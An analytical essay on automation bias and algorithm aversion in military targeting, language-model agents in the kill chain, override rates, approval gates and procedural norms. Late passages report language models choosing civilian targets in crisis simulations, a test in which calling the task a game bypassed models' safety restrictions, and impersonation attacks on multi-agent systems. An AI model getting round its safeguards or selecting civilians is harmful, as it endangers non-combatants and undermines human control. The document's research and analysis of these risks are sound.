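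To isolate these errors, researchers usually have each participant judge a case alone, show them advice that is randomly right or wrong, and then ask for a final judgement. If people often abandon right answers after wrong advice, the advice is probably responsible, though some might have changed their minds anyway. To test whether it matters that a machine gave the advice, researchers give other participants identically worded advice and attribute it to a person. This design measures commission errors, but measuring omission errors requires cases in which the machine misses something and the participant can still act.

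### Identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment with roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which the aircraft was partly hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds, a "team member" then offered an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers described this adviser as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

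Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted their first answer about half the time. Assuming they rarely changed an answer when the adviser agreed with it, they deferred to the adviser in nearly half of the disagreements.

How readily participants deferred to the AI depended on how much they knew about AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured with an index combining quiz answers, familiarity and experience. In their model, the chance of changing an answer was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, 25% in the middle and 16% at the top. They conclude that people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot get the balance about right. Skill also mattered, with participants who got every practice round right changing their answers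 after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

This curve is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because it includes every change of answer, even those from wrong to right. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, and guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who does little better than guessing has good reason to listen to an extensively tested adviser. There are also few people at the top of the index, since only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

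Another of their results is better evidence that knowledge of AI helps. Among participants who had done badly during practice, the share of changed answers that corrected a mistake rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as knowledge of AI increased. Those who knew more seem to have been better at judging when to follow the machine's recommendation, which can't be seen from the number of changed answers alone.

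### Simulated drone strikes

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much greater deference. The researchers first reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. Participants then saw eight aerial images, each for about two-thirds of a second and each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilian allies. One image reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot then gave its own answer, and participants answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile.

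In two experiments, one in a laboratory with 135 people and one online with 423, participants identified possible targets and decided whether to kill them, with advice from a robot. The robot told participants it could make mistakes, and its advice was in fact random. When it disagreed with them, they reversed their identification in 58% of cases in the laboratory and 67% online, and reversed the decision on whether to kill about as often. In these trials, accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the laboratory and from 65% to 41% online, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

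The robot's appearance mattered little. A life-sized humanoid in the room was no more persuasive than a projection of it. Online, people reversed their decisions 65% of the time when a machine gave its opinion in a text box and 68% of the time when a humanoid spoke. Participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, and those who thought it more intelligent reversed their decisions more often.

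The advice was worthless, so "overtrust" is a fair term in one sense, but the participants had no way to know this because nobody told them whether their answers were right. They were only about 55% confident in their first answers, and those who changed their answers had been less confident than those who kept them. Changing your answer is reasonable if you barely remember an image and believe your partner is better at identifying it. The mistake was to assume, without evidence, that the machine was competent. Armies could make the same mistake with new software, particularly if they rarely learn who was in the building they hit.

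The experiment also had no human adviser, so it can't show that people defer to robots more than to a confident colleague. Holbrook and colleagues say their task did not resemble real military procedure and call for studies with trained personnel.

### People with military or medical training

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey aged 25 or under who had attended university. After adjusting for practice scores, knowledge of AI, age and sex, they estimated that cadets had about an 8% chance of following wrong advice, compared with about 18% for the others, in the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture.

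Training might explain this difference, but the comparison can't establish that. The army selects its cadets, fewer than half of those invited took part, and the civilians had done the task in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets also got 77% of practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians, and an adjustment based on five practice rounds may not fully remove that advantage.

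The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and concludes that aversion was far more common than automation bias. The 45% figure is probably much too high. For cadets, it is based on 229 rejections in 516 trials, but 516 is about the number of easier rounds in which they received any AI advice, right or wrong. The advice was right in about half of those rounds, or about 258, so cadets would have had to reject nearly nine in ten correct recommendations, even though they usually got the answer right without help. Most of the counted rejections were probably cases in which cadets already had the right answer and so had nothing to change.

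Experts working in their own field also make more mistakes when a machine's recommendation is wrong, though experience helps. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20%. For very experienced readers, it fell from 82% to 46%.

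Physicians may respond to language models in a similar way. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians who made diagnoses with a language model showed significant automation bias, even when the model was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that fluent, confident text might make the problem worse, but the studies it reviewed had not tested this directly.

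In the experiment closest to real targeting, however, participants were reluctant to rely on the software. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested a replica of a military targeting decision support system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of this algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, but that more detailed information removed this gap. He and his colleagues found no automation bias, though he cautions that this is a single study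 with clear limitations.

The lower approval rate seriously challenges the view that soldiers simply approve whatever the machine proposes. It shows that participants discounted the machine's proposals, but not that they could tell the good ones from the bad. Participants also knew that no real strike would follow, and they may have wanted to look careful.

The result seems to conflict with the officer's description of 20-second reviews in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues, citing The Washington Post, think such reports were probably incorrect and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. But both accounts could be true. The officers who spoke to Abraham said they had permission to adopt Lavender's lists without checking the reasons, and someone who distrusts a machine may still follow an order to use its output. An experiment without such an order measures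 only the person's own attitude. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that when procedures tell staff to trust a system too much, the organisation has failed, not the operator.

Experiments outside the military have also found distrust. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, 57 computer science students judged recommendations about cyber threats and tended to disagree with those attributed to AI, but they didn't consider the AI's recommendations any more biased than a person's.

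### A machine's advice and a colleague's

The argument for a new kind of agency depends on people treating a machine's label differently from a colleague's, and the experiments provide little evidence that they do. The West Point cadets changed their answers about as often in response to a human analyst as to an algorithm. Participants in the nine-country sample tended to favor the human adviser when both advisers were well tested, and the AI when both were still in testing.

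In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) looked for a difference between robot and human advisers after participants had worked with them for much longer. For three months, 62 American cadets did command exercises, 41 with a robot adviser and 21 with a human one. They then faced an imaginary war and chose among five ways of dividing the deaths between soldiers and civilians. Sacrificing all the soldiers would lead to about six million deaths in total, and sacrificing all the civilians would lead to about four million.

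After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 49% of the cadets advised by a robot and 48% of those advised by a person changed their choice. The adviser then recommended the opposite, minimising civilian deaths, and 28 of the 30 who had changed their choice did so again. About two-thirds of all the cadets ended with their original choice, and nearly all the rest protected civilians more than they had at the start.

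Several cadets in the robot group wrote that they didn't trust a computer's morals, but the group as a whole shifted its answers as much as the group with a human adviser. This is a reason to be cautious about interviews in which officers say that software doesn't sway them. The sample was small, though, and no group answered the question three times without advice, so some cadets may have shifted just because they were asked repeatedly. The dilemma also had no right answer, so the shifts are evidence of influence but not of bias.

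The Israeli experiment did find a difference, but participants resisted advice from the machine more than advice from the human. Together, these studies support the claim that advice causes people to change their decisions, but they give little support to the idea that advice has more influence because it comes from a machine.

The wording of the advice may also matter. *Teammates Instead of Tools* describes a team exercise in which participants distrusted a software agent most when it only gave advice. The researchers suggest its phrasing could be the reason. As an adviser, the agent reported what it "thinks" a target is, which may prompt people to ask why. In another version, it reported that it had "marked" the target, which people may accept without question. This explanation is a guess about a side result, but an army could easily test it by changing one word on a screen.

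The relational claim, that working with a machine changes how a person judges, needs evidence from people who no longer have the machine. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* provides some. People who had classified images with help from a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. The errors did not fade over the following trials, and they spread to ambiguous images, which suggests that people had learned the machine's rule. The experiment resembles the test proposed earlier for officers, in which the software is switched off, but its participants had used the AI for a series of trials rather than six months of work. It also did not compare the AI with a biased human teacher, who might have passed on errors just as well.

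### What an override rate measures

An army can't run an experiment on every strike, so it might look at how often reviewers reject the software's recommendations. Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. A careful reviewer rejects 30% of the wrong ones and 2% of the sound ones, or 48 in total. A hasty reviewer rejects 5% of the wrong ones and 0.5% of the sound ones, or about 10 in total. A third reviewer also rejects 48, but picks them at random.

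| | Careful | Hasty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected (of 100) | 30 | 5 | about 5 |
| Sound recommendations rejected (of 900) | 18 | 4 or 5 | about 43 |
| Outcomes changed | 48 | about 10 | 48 |
| Override rate | 4.8% | about 1% | 4.8% |
| Errors left | 88 | about 100 | about 138 |

Without a reviewer, there would be 100 errors. The hasty reviewer would barely reduce that number, and even the careful one would reduce it by only 12. With either reviewer, the records would show that a person had made 1,000 formal decisions.

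The careful reviewer improves on the software's results and the reviewer who rejects recommendations at random makes them much worse, but both have the same override rate. The army can tell them apart only if it knows which rejections were right.

Adding up the errors also treats a wrongful strike and a lost lawful target as equal, which they aren't. The careful reviewer stops 30 wrongful strikes but loses 18 lawful targets. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the targets are, as it does when setting a detection threshold.

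The override rate is an even poorer measure of agency. Suppose an analyst studies the raw video of 50 buildings before seeing the software's recommendations, and concludes that all 50 are lawful targets. The software recommends the same 50, so the analyst overrides nothing. A colleague who approves all 50 without looking has the same override rate. The two differ in what they would have done if a family had been living in one of the buildings, which a record of approvals doesn't show.

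*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that studies often measure whether people rely on an AI appropriately by counting how often they agree with it and follow its predictions. These counts alone don't separate people who already agreed with the AI from people who gave way to it. Experiments that record a first judgement can at least make that distinction. An army could do the same by having some reviewers record their own assessment before the software shows its recommendation.

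It could also insert deliberate mistakes into the queue of recommendations, with safeguards so that nobody acts on them. If it inserts 20, a reviewer who catches 14 is plainly examining the evidence, and one who catches only one probably isn't. The fakes would have to resemble the software's real mistakes, because something like a hospital labelled as a tank would be too easy to catch.

Neither method would reveal a target or an alternative that the software never showed. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) describes automation bias as a commander seeing several plausible targets and giving too much weight to the one the system recommends. According to the commentary, AI can also narrow the options long before a commander knows there was a choice. Reviewers can't override an omission they don't know about, so their override rate could seem acceptable even while the software determines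 which options they consider.

Shereshevsky thinks the deeper risk is that software finds so many lawful targets that armies strike ones they would once have left alone. Destruction could then grow even if every approval were correct and the override rate were close to zero. He presents this as theory, not as a finding.

### From the screen to the command post

The effect sizes in these experiments should not be carried over to real targeting. A two-thirds reversal rate, for example, is no basis for predicting that officers will give way in two-thirds of disagreements. Holbrook's participants had to rely on a glimpse alone, whereas a targeting team can often request another image or ask an analyst. The advice in the aircraft and drone experiments was also wrong about half the time, and no army would knowingly keep software that inaccurate.

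But some of the differences suggest that real reviewers could do worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. A reviewer who has seen 200 good recommendations in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be bad. Participants in the aircraft and drone experiments also had to form their own view before they saw any advice, while a reviewer in the field often starts with the machine's nomination.

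Fatigue, which is common in war, can also change how people respond to machine recommendations. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested software that cues operators to possible undersea threats. When participants were alert, the cues did not improve their performance. When they were tired, their detection with the cues held up, but they became more confident in their false alarms. That is a problem for a team that relies on operators' doubt to trigger a second look.

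People's trust in an AI teammate drops quickly after a failure and recovers slowly, according to the review *From testbeds to high-stakes work*. A unit that has just struck the wrong house might reject good recommendations for weeks, while another unit with the same software and no known mistakes keeps approving everything. The two units could therefore have very different override rates even if they are equally skilled.

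Training seems to reduce deference but not remove it. The cadets did better than the civilians, and experienced radiologists did better than inexperienced ones, but even the experienced radiologists made many mistakes when the machine was wrong. Targeting officers are unlikely to be immune, though they probably defer less readily than Holbrook's volunteers, given how the Israeli personnel behaved. The experiments establish that a recommendation can change a trained person's judgement. Only a test of a particular unit, with its own software, orders and workload, could show how often that happens there.

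### Remedies

Armies often propose training as the solution, and the West Point results are encouraging, but the study did not randomly assign cadets to training. An academy could run a much better test by teaching a randomly chosen half of a class about the software's typical failures, then giving everyone the same mixture of right and wrong recommendations. It would need to report both kinds of error, because a course that only makes people more suspicious would reduce wrongful approvals but increase wrongful rejections.

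Telling reviewers how well tested a system is affects what they do, at least among cadets. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still in testing, while civilians of the same age hardly distinguished between the two. The researchers had made both advisers right or wrong at random, so heeding the description could not have improved anyone's answers. Information about testing is useful only if it is true for the place where the army is fighting.

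Explanations have stronger experimental support. In the Israeli experiments, explanatory features reduced algorithm aversion and, according to the abstract, led to more thoughtful evaluation. Removing unjustified distrust is an improvement if the recommendations are good, but an explanation that makes people comfortable with them could do harm if many are wrong. Kahn and colleagues point to research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The same research supports designs that make people check the output themselves.

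Delaying the machine's advice, or showing it only when the reviewer asks, can push people to think a problem through before they take a shortcut. Psychologists call such devices "cognitive forcing functions". Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which they reduced overtrust among people planning healthy meals. Holbrook's team suggests that required deliberation or optional advice might also help in decisions about force, but did not test either.

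The study's own results are a reason not to expect too much from delaying the robot's recommendation. All participants committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. They might have deferred even more if the robot had spoken first, but the experiment did not test this. Answering first probably helps most when the reviewer has solid evidence, because someone who is guessing has little reason to keep their answer.

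Requiring reviewers to write down their reasons is another plausible safeguard. Tossell and colleagues asked every cadet to explain each choice made after advice, and about half still moved toward the adviser's first recommendation. Because no cadets were exempt, there is no way to tell whether more would have moved without the requirement. Many of the explanations repeated the adviser's argument about the total number of deaths. In targeting, a reviewer could similarly copy the software's summary into the box for reasons. A form that asks what evidence the reviewer found independently would be harder to fill in without looking for any.

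## What changes when language-model agents plan and interpret

In the experiments on machine advice, the researchers set the question, such as who an aircraft belonged to, and the software only answered it. An agent built on a language model can start from a much looser request and generate the questions itself. A language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers turn one into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as databases, search engines or drone controls, and running it in a loop. The model receives a goal and drafts a plan. It then calls a tool and uses the result to revise the plan, repeating these steps until its output marks the goal as met.

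A commander can tell a language-model agent in plain English, halfway through an operation, that finding a hostage now matters most. The philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2026) points out in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that a drone's recognition software can't take such an instruction. The software runs the same steps in the same order every time, and its developers must anticipate everything it should look for.

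An agent's performance is also harder to judge. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, observes that operators can in principle check a vehicle classifier's answer and retrain the model if it was wrong, but that language models used for intelligence analysis and planning pose a different problem. The question of whether a vehicle is a tank has one right answer, but two competent staffs could write different good plans for the same operation.

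### One order, step by step

Davidovic imagines a commander who tells an agent, "we think there's a hostage on one of these trucks, figure out which one." The table traces that order through data fusion, which combines reports from many sensors into one picture. Some details are hers and the rest are hypothetical. The second column lists the points where the agent has to interpret what the commander meant.

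| What the agent does | What the order left open |
|---|---|
| Lists the trucks to watch | Whether "these trucks" includes one that turned off the road ten minutes ago |
| Sets smaller goals, such as finding out what the hostage was wearing | What counts as evidence of a hostage |
| Sends a drone lower for a better view | Whether the commander would risk letting the guards hear it |
| Treats a radar track at 45 mph and a camera track at 38 mph as one truck | How much disagreement between sensors to tolerate |
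| Retrieves a record that shade once changed a vehicle's colour, and accepts a fainter match with the hostage's blue clothing | How sure the commander wants to be |
| Reports a truck, keeps searching or asks for guidance | What the commander will do with the answer |
| Writes a summary | Which doubts the commander would want to hear about |

"Interpret" here doesn't imply that the software understands anything. It means only that the software's output settled a question the order left open.

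How much confidence is enough depends on the commander's purpose. If the agent identifies the hostage's truck with 80% confidence, that is enough for a commander who wants to follow it. But a commander who wants to bomb all the other trucks would be accepting a 20% chance of killing the hostage. The order was the same in both cases, but a staff officer who had attended the morning's briefing would probably know which purpose the commander had in mind.

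With fixed software, an engineer also settles questions like these, for example by choosing a detection threshold, but does so before the mission, and a commander can ask about the choice. An agent settles them during the mission and may settle them differently next time.

### Davidovic's argument

Davidovic argues that some agents of this kind don't belong in the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Her argument has four premises:

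1. Four features make agents useful. Through initiative, an agent collects more data or redirects sensors without going back to a person. Through interpretation, it combines images, intercepts and written reports that don't fit a common format. Goal-directedness lets it turn an order such as "maintain air superiority over sector 7" into smaller tasks and reorder them when a new radar track appears. With dynamic memory, it can raise the threat level of a quiet area because a similar radar pattern once preceded an ambush.
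2. The same features take authority away from people. She means both "epistemic authority", the right and duty to form the beliefs that matter, and "normative authority", the right and power to make morally and legally important choices. An agent that sets its own confidence level affects what the staff believe, and one that reorders goals changes what the commander's intent amounts to in practice.
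3. People want human judgement in the kill chain for various reasons, including safety, responsibility, dignity and stable institutions. For any of these purposes, she argues, a person's judgement must be a key part of the explanation and justification of what happened. She means an ordinary explanation, the factors someone would mention first if asked why a strike took place.
4. Data fusion and intelligence analysis often largely explain why a force struck one target and not another.

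She concludes that a force cannot hand this work to such agents and still meet the requirement for "context-appropriate human judgment and control" that states are negotiating at the United Nations. She doesn't object to every use of agents, and she thinks human involvement can reduce the risks of simpler recognition software.

The second premise needs care because her definition of authority includes a right. An agent that picks a confidence level has taken over a power in practice, but the commander still has the legal duty to verify the target. At most, the commander has lost the ability to exercise the authority properly, not the authority itself. That loss would be enough for her conclusion if it were nearly complete. But she infers it from how agents work, not from observing a staff that uses them. In her own example, the commander still chose the mission and still decides what to do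 about the truck.

Her argument is a version of the relational claim about judgement, and it doesn't require the machine to be a moral agent. Researchers could test it by measuring how often officers notice evidence that the machine left out.

### Three objections and her replies

Davidovic first considers the objection that people exercise judgement when they design and test an agent, which many policy proposals already count as a form of human control. She agrees that a person needn't decide every step. But once an agent has divided up a goal and revised its plan using its own memory, she thinks neither the developer's intent nor the commander's can explain the result. Her reply is strongest for agents that run for weeks and accumulate records. If developers clear the memory after each mission and allow only a short list of tools, tests before deployment are a much better guide to what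 the agent will do, though the agent becomes somewhat less useful.

Another objection is that people could supervise the agent as it works. She takes this seriously, but doubts that anyone could follow so many steps in real time, especially since a language model's output can vary between runs. Supervisors would need help from other AI tools, which would also have to interpret. The supervisors would then be judging whether the agent was working properly rather than whether a truck was a lawful target.

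A critic might object that a person still approves the strike. Davidovic compares this with a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer passed on the evidence against him but left out his alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the officer's selection of evidence explains the mistake. The analogy fits reviewers who see only the file a program has assembled. But it also counts against the idea that language-model agents bring something new, because the officer who selected the evidence was human.

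### Staff officers also interpret orders

Commanders have always relied on other people to interpret orders and information. Armies teach officers to act on a commander's intent when circumstances change, and a large headquarters has hundreds of people who summarise, filter and rank information before the commander sees it. Delegating interpretation does not by itself remove judgement from a commander's decisions, since commanders were delegating it long before computers. Programmable Mutter's *AI is a bureaucratic technology* argues that the important issue in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the bureaucratic uses of AI in war, not the prospect of a robot army.

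Davidovic could answer that her minimum standard requires a human judgement in the explanation, but not necessarily the commander's. An analyst who decides that two tracks are one truck supplies that judgement and can be questioned by an investigator, whereas there may be nobody to question if an agent decides it. This seems to me a correct reading of her standard, but it makes her worry about distance less convincing, since a general with 200 analysts is also far from the sensor data.

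Officers also differ from agents in that they share training with the commander and know many things that nobody would put in an order, such as the need to keep guards from hearing a drone. They can face punishment for a reckless guess, and an officer's odd reading of an order doesn't spread to every headquarters, as a shared model's reading can. But officers also protect their careers and forget why they left something out.

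An army could measure part of this difference by giving the same ambiguous orders to staff teams and to agents. The commanders who wrote the orders would then judge which results matched what they had meant, without knowing whether people or agents had produced them. If agents did as well as the staff teams, the case against using them would rest more on responsibility than on the risk of misunderstanding.

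### Approval points and logs

Fixed approval points would restore some human control. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for the Brazilian armed forces in which one coordinating agent divides a request among specialised agents. A human must approve any recommendation that could affect operations or weapons. The agents may suggest countermeasures but never carry out an attack, and the system logs each instruction and who gave it. The design is still a concept, and nobody has yet tried it in an exercise.

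Davidovic doubts rules about when an agent must consult a person, because a language model may have to interpret them. That is true of rules in the model's instructions, but engineers can also put a rule in ordinary code outside the model, which blocks every command to a drone until a person approves it. The model can't get around this check by reinterpreting the rule, provided it has no other way to send commands to the drone. Davidovic herself recommends including parts that no language model interprets.

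In the truck example, a gate of this kind would let the commander stop the drone from flying lower and alarming the guards. It wouldn't help with the two tracks that the agent merged into one truck, because merging them sends no command. Adding a gate for every such choice would be impractical. If the agent settled 400 open questions, a person who spent a minute on each would need almost seven hours.

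Logs have a similar limit. Braga and colleagues propose measuring the share of recommendations that arrive with a complete chain of evidence back to their sources. But that chain covers only what the agent used, so the prosecutor's file could pass this test and still lack the alibi. An investigator with a full log could learn more by removing one item, such as the blue clothing, and rerunning the task many times, because the output varies between runs.

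Gates therefore give people back the power to stop an action, and logs help them reconstruct it afterwards. Restoring human judgement to data fusion itself requires someone to examine the raw data, at least for a sample of cases and for every case where a mistake could kill civilians.

The approval gates also depend on the agents working as designed. Braga and colleagues cite research in which agents performed much worse as tasks grew longer. In other research, attacks on systems of communicating agents, such as one agent impersonating another, succeeded up to 100% of the time without adequate safeguards. If an enemy carried out such an attack, an officer at an approval gate could be reviewing a recommendation that the enemy had helped write.

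### Fifteen thousand reasons to suspect a house

An agent can also mislead people by doing exactly what they ask. Andrew Moore, a former director of Google Cloud AI, became US Central Command's first AI adviser, according to Fox News. In a November 2026 interview, he described a hypothetical soldier who suspects a house in a civilian area and thinks a black pickup parked nearby may have a military connection. The soldier asks an AI system for evidence to support the idea instead of testing it. The system returns 15,000 items within seconds, but the house may still be the wrong target.

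This version of the example comes from Iran's Young Journalists Club, which credits the Fars news agency. Both have close ties to the Iranian state and a motive to make American targeting look careless. But Moore's example is a thought experiment, not a report of a strike, so its value depends mainly on whether its reasoning is sound.

Suppose a soldier suspects that a house is a military site and asks a language-model agent for supporting evidence. If the house has a 5% chance of being one, and each item is twice as likely to turn up if it is, ten independent items would raise the chance to about 98%. If all ten repeat a single informant's report, they count as one item, and the chance is only about 10%. The soldier's request weakens the evidence further, because the agent has been asked to return only items that fit the suspicion. A large enough archive probably contains thousands of such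 items about almost any house, so finding them is little reason to believe it is a military site.

In Moore's case, unlike the one Davidovic fears, the soldier kept the initiative and the agent followed the order faithfully. A human judgement would even be the main explanation for the strike. A very bad decision can therefore meet Davidovic's minimum standard, so it can't be the only safeguard. The obvious remedy is to have the agent search just as hard for evidence that the house is a home, and to group pieces of evidence that share a source. Moore himself wants officers to be able to inspect the chain of evidence, and argues that the speed of AI should leave people more time to judge.

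### Plans and systems in use

The US Defense Department's AI strategy of January 2026 commits the department to developing agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (quoted in Davidovic). Days later, its Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for software that lets commanders direct groups of autonomous vehicles in plain language. These documents are good evidence of what the department wants, but they don't show that it has fielded such agents.

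*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists several military contracts, including one for Thunderforge, which the US Department of Defense awarded to Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft in March 2025. Thunderforge's agents are meant to draft operations plans and orders, then test courses of action in simulated wargames. Deployment is planned first for the American commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific. In June and July 2025, the department also signed contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to develop agents for military work.

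The Pentagon has been slower to fill oversight posts. Its AI office had filled only three of its ten authorised posts for responsible AI by February 2026, according to a US Government Accountability Office finding reported by Young Journalists Club.

The best-documented operational use of a language model is Claude's role in Maven during the war with Iran. In Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Katrina Manson says that Central Command has confirmed using a variety of AI tools but hasn't named Maven, and that she identified both Maven and Claude through her own reporting. In an NPR interview copied by Stealth Edit Watch, she explains that computer vision picks out objects on the map, while Claude processes data from a system that draws on more than 160 intelligence feeds. This places Claude close to data fusion, but doesn't establish that it redirects sensors, sets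 its own goals or determines when to consult an officer.

Manson also told GZERO Media (2026) about an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little idea why the machine had flagged them. If the targeter's experience is common, Davidovic's concern about the final human decision applies even when the system is not a true agent.

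The evidence about other models is thinner. A sworn declaration described the use of xAI's Grok in connection with the Iran campaign, but *When a Guess Becomes a Target* (Daitzman) finds nothing in the public record establishing that Grok selected targets, authorised strikes or fired weapons. Some military uses have little to do with targeting. *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) reports that during the same war, technical staff built AI bots at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies.

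Google's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon covers classified work. It rules out use in autonomous weapons, including target selection, without "appropriate human oversight and control", according to the BBC, as cited in *Google DeepMind Engineers Quit Over Military AI* (Dennis, 2026). If Davidovic is right, an officer's final approval wouldn't meet that condition when an agent has chosen the evidence, though the Pentagon could well read the condition differently.

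### Tests of language models on military decisions

Drinkall ran 90 simulations of an international crisis, set in three regions, in which language models played nations and chose actions over several turns. He used the released versions of GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, without military training. All three models targeted civilian objects, breaching the legal duty to distinguish them from military ones, at rates between 16.7% and 66.7%.

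LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, while Gemini-2.5 chose 0.90. On a score for simulated civilian casualties, LLaMA-3.1 averaged 28.4 and Gemini-2.5 17.6. An army that picks one model over another is therefore also choosing how much its plans are likely to endanger civilians, as Drinkall argues, even if its buyers compared only price and speed.

Across the simulations, the average casualty score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Models may tolerate more harm as a conflict goes on, which would be a serious problem for agents that build on their own past decisions. But the crisis itself may have escalated as the simulated nations struck each other, and human players might have escalated too. Drinkall doesn't claim to predict how systems adapted for military use would behave, and newer models have since replaced the ones he tested.

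Minval Politika's *Нейросети научились выбирать цели для убийства* reports on a November 2026 test of more recent models. The American startup Vals AI had leading American and Chinese models choose targets from drone and satellite images in simulated autonomous operations. The models often chose civilians, ambulances, and wounded or surrendering soldiers. Presenting the task as a computer game was enough to bypass their safety restrictions, and most models continued after receiving information about casualties.

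In one scenario, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 chose the school in Minab as a target 70% of the time. How badly this reflects on the model depends on the information it was given. If the scenario labelled the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, the model repeated the mistake in the American database, but if it had only a picture showing a football pitch and painted walls, the model made the mistake itself.

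The result gives some reason to doubt that AI would have prevented the real strike. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because a simple internet search could have revealed the school, which appeared in Iranian business listings. An agent with internet access and an order to look for reasons not to strike might well have found it, but a model that receives an image and an order to choose a target may never run the search.

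## How repeated use changes the standard of adequate human judgement

The artillery targeter who ended up accepting whatever Maven flagged had formed a habit. One person's habit matters little outside their unit, but armies train new crews to work as the old ones did, and they write manuals and buy equipment to match. Hendrik Huelss and Ingvild Bode of the University of Southern Denmark argue that repetition can change the standard, so that the amount of judgement people usually exercise becomes the amount expected of them.

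### From routine to standard

Huelss set out the mechanism in *Norms Are What Machines Make of Them*, a theoretical article from 2020. An imaginary air defence crew can illustrate its steps:

1. The system presents a version of reality. The crew sees a symbol with a category, a speed and a course, but never the aircraft itself.
2. The crew acts within that version. It can fire or hold, but the screen offers little help in working out whether the category is right.
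3. The routine becomes normal. After hundreds of drills in which every missile symbol stood for a missile, crews fire promptly and instructors mark hesitation as a fault.
4. The routine defines what is acceptable. When investigators ask whether a crew used enough judgement, they compare it with what crews usually do.

The result is a procedural norm, a standard of acceptable conduct that comes from how forces routinely operate a system, without anyone having to propose it or vote on it. Bode and Huelss (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*, contrast such norms with standards that states debate and write down, like the ban on blinding lasers, which diplomats agreed on before the weapons were fully operational. A procedural norm isn't customary international law, because that requires states to accept a practice as law, and a crew that lets software sort its radar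 tracks isn't taking a legal position.

The step from "normal" to "acceptable" is the hardest to prove. Most drivers may exceed the speed limit and still agree that they shouldn't. To show that a norm has changed, a researcher has to find people treating the routine as correct, for example by penalising those who depart from it or excusing those who followed it with disastrous results.

This happened with submarines, one of four weapons whose history Bode and Huelss trace. A 1936 protocol generally forbade submarines to sink merchant ships before the people aboard were safe. By 1945, submarines of several navies had sunk many merchant ships without warning. The Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the rule but did not base his sentence on it, partly because American submarines had done the same in the Pacific. Practice had weakened the rule without anyone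 rewriting it. But the US Navy had ordered unrestricted submarine warfare within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, so the change there began with an order rather than with captains' gradual habits.

Bode and Huelss make a similar point about armed drones, which seem to have made targeted killing acceptable to some states. In this case too, governments chose the policy and defended it in legal terms, so it is hard to tell how much the drones contributed.

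### What a Patriot crew does

Air defence is a better test, because crews have worked with heavy automation for decades, mostly out of public view. Patriot, an American system that entered service in the 1980s, has a radar, launchers and a control vehicle with a small crew. Engineers designed it to shoot down aircraft and later adapted it to intercept ballistic missiles.

The radar finds and follows objects in the air. Software classifies them, for example as aircraft or missiles, by features like speed, height and flight path. The system also sends a coded radio query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically. It then ranks the threats and shows the crew which ones to engage.

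In semi-automatic mode, a crew member has to authorise each launch. Changing that one setting to automatic moves the crew from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where the system launches unless someone stops it.

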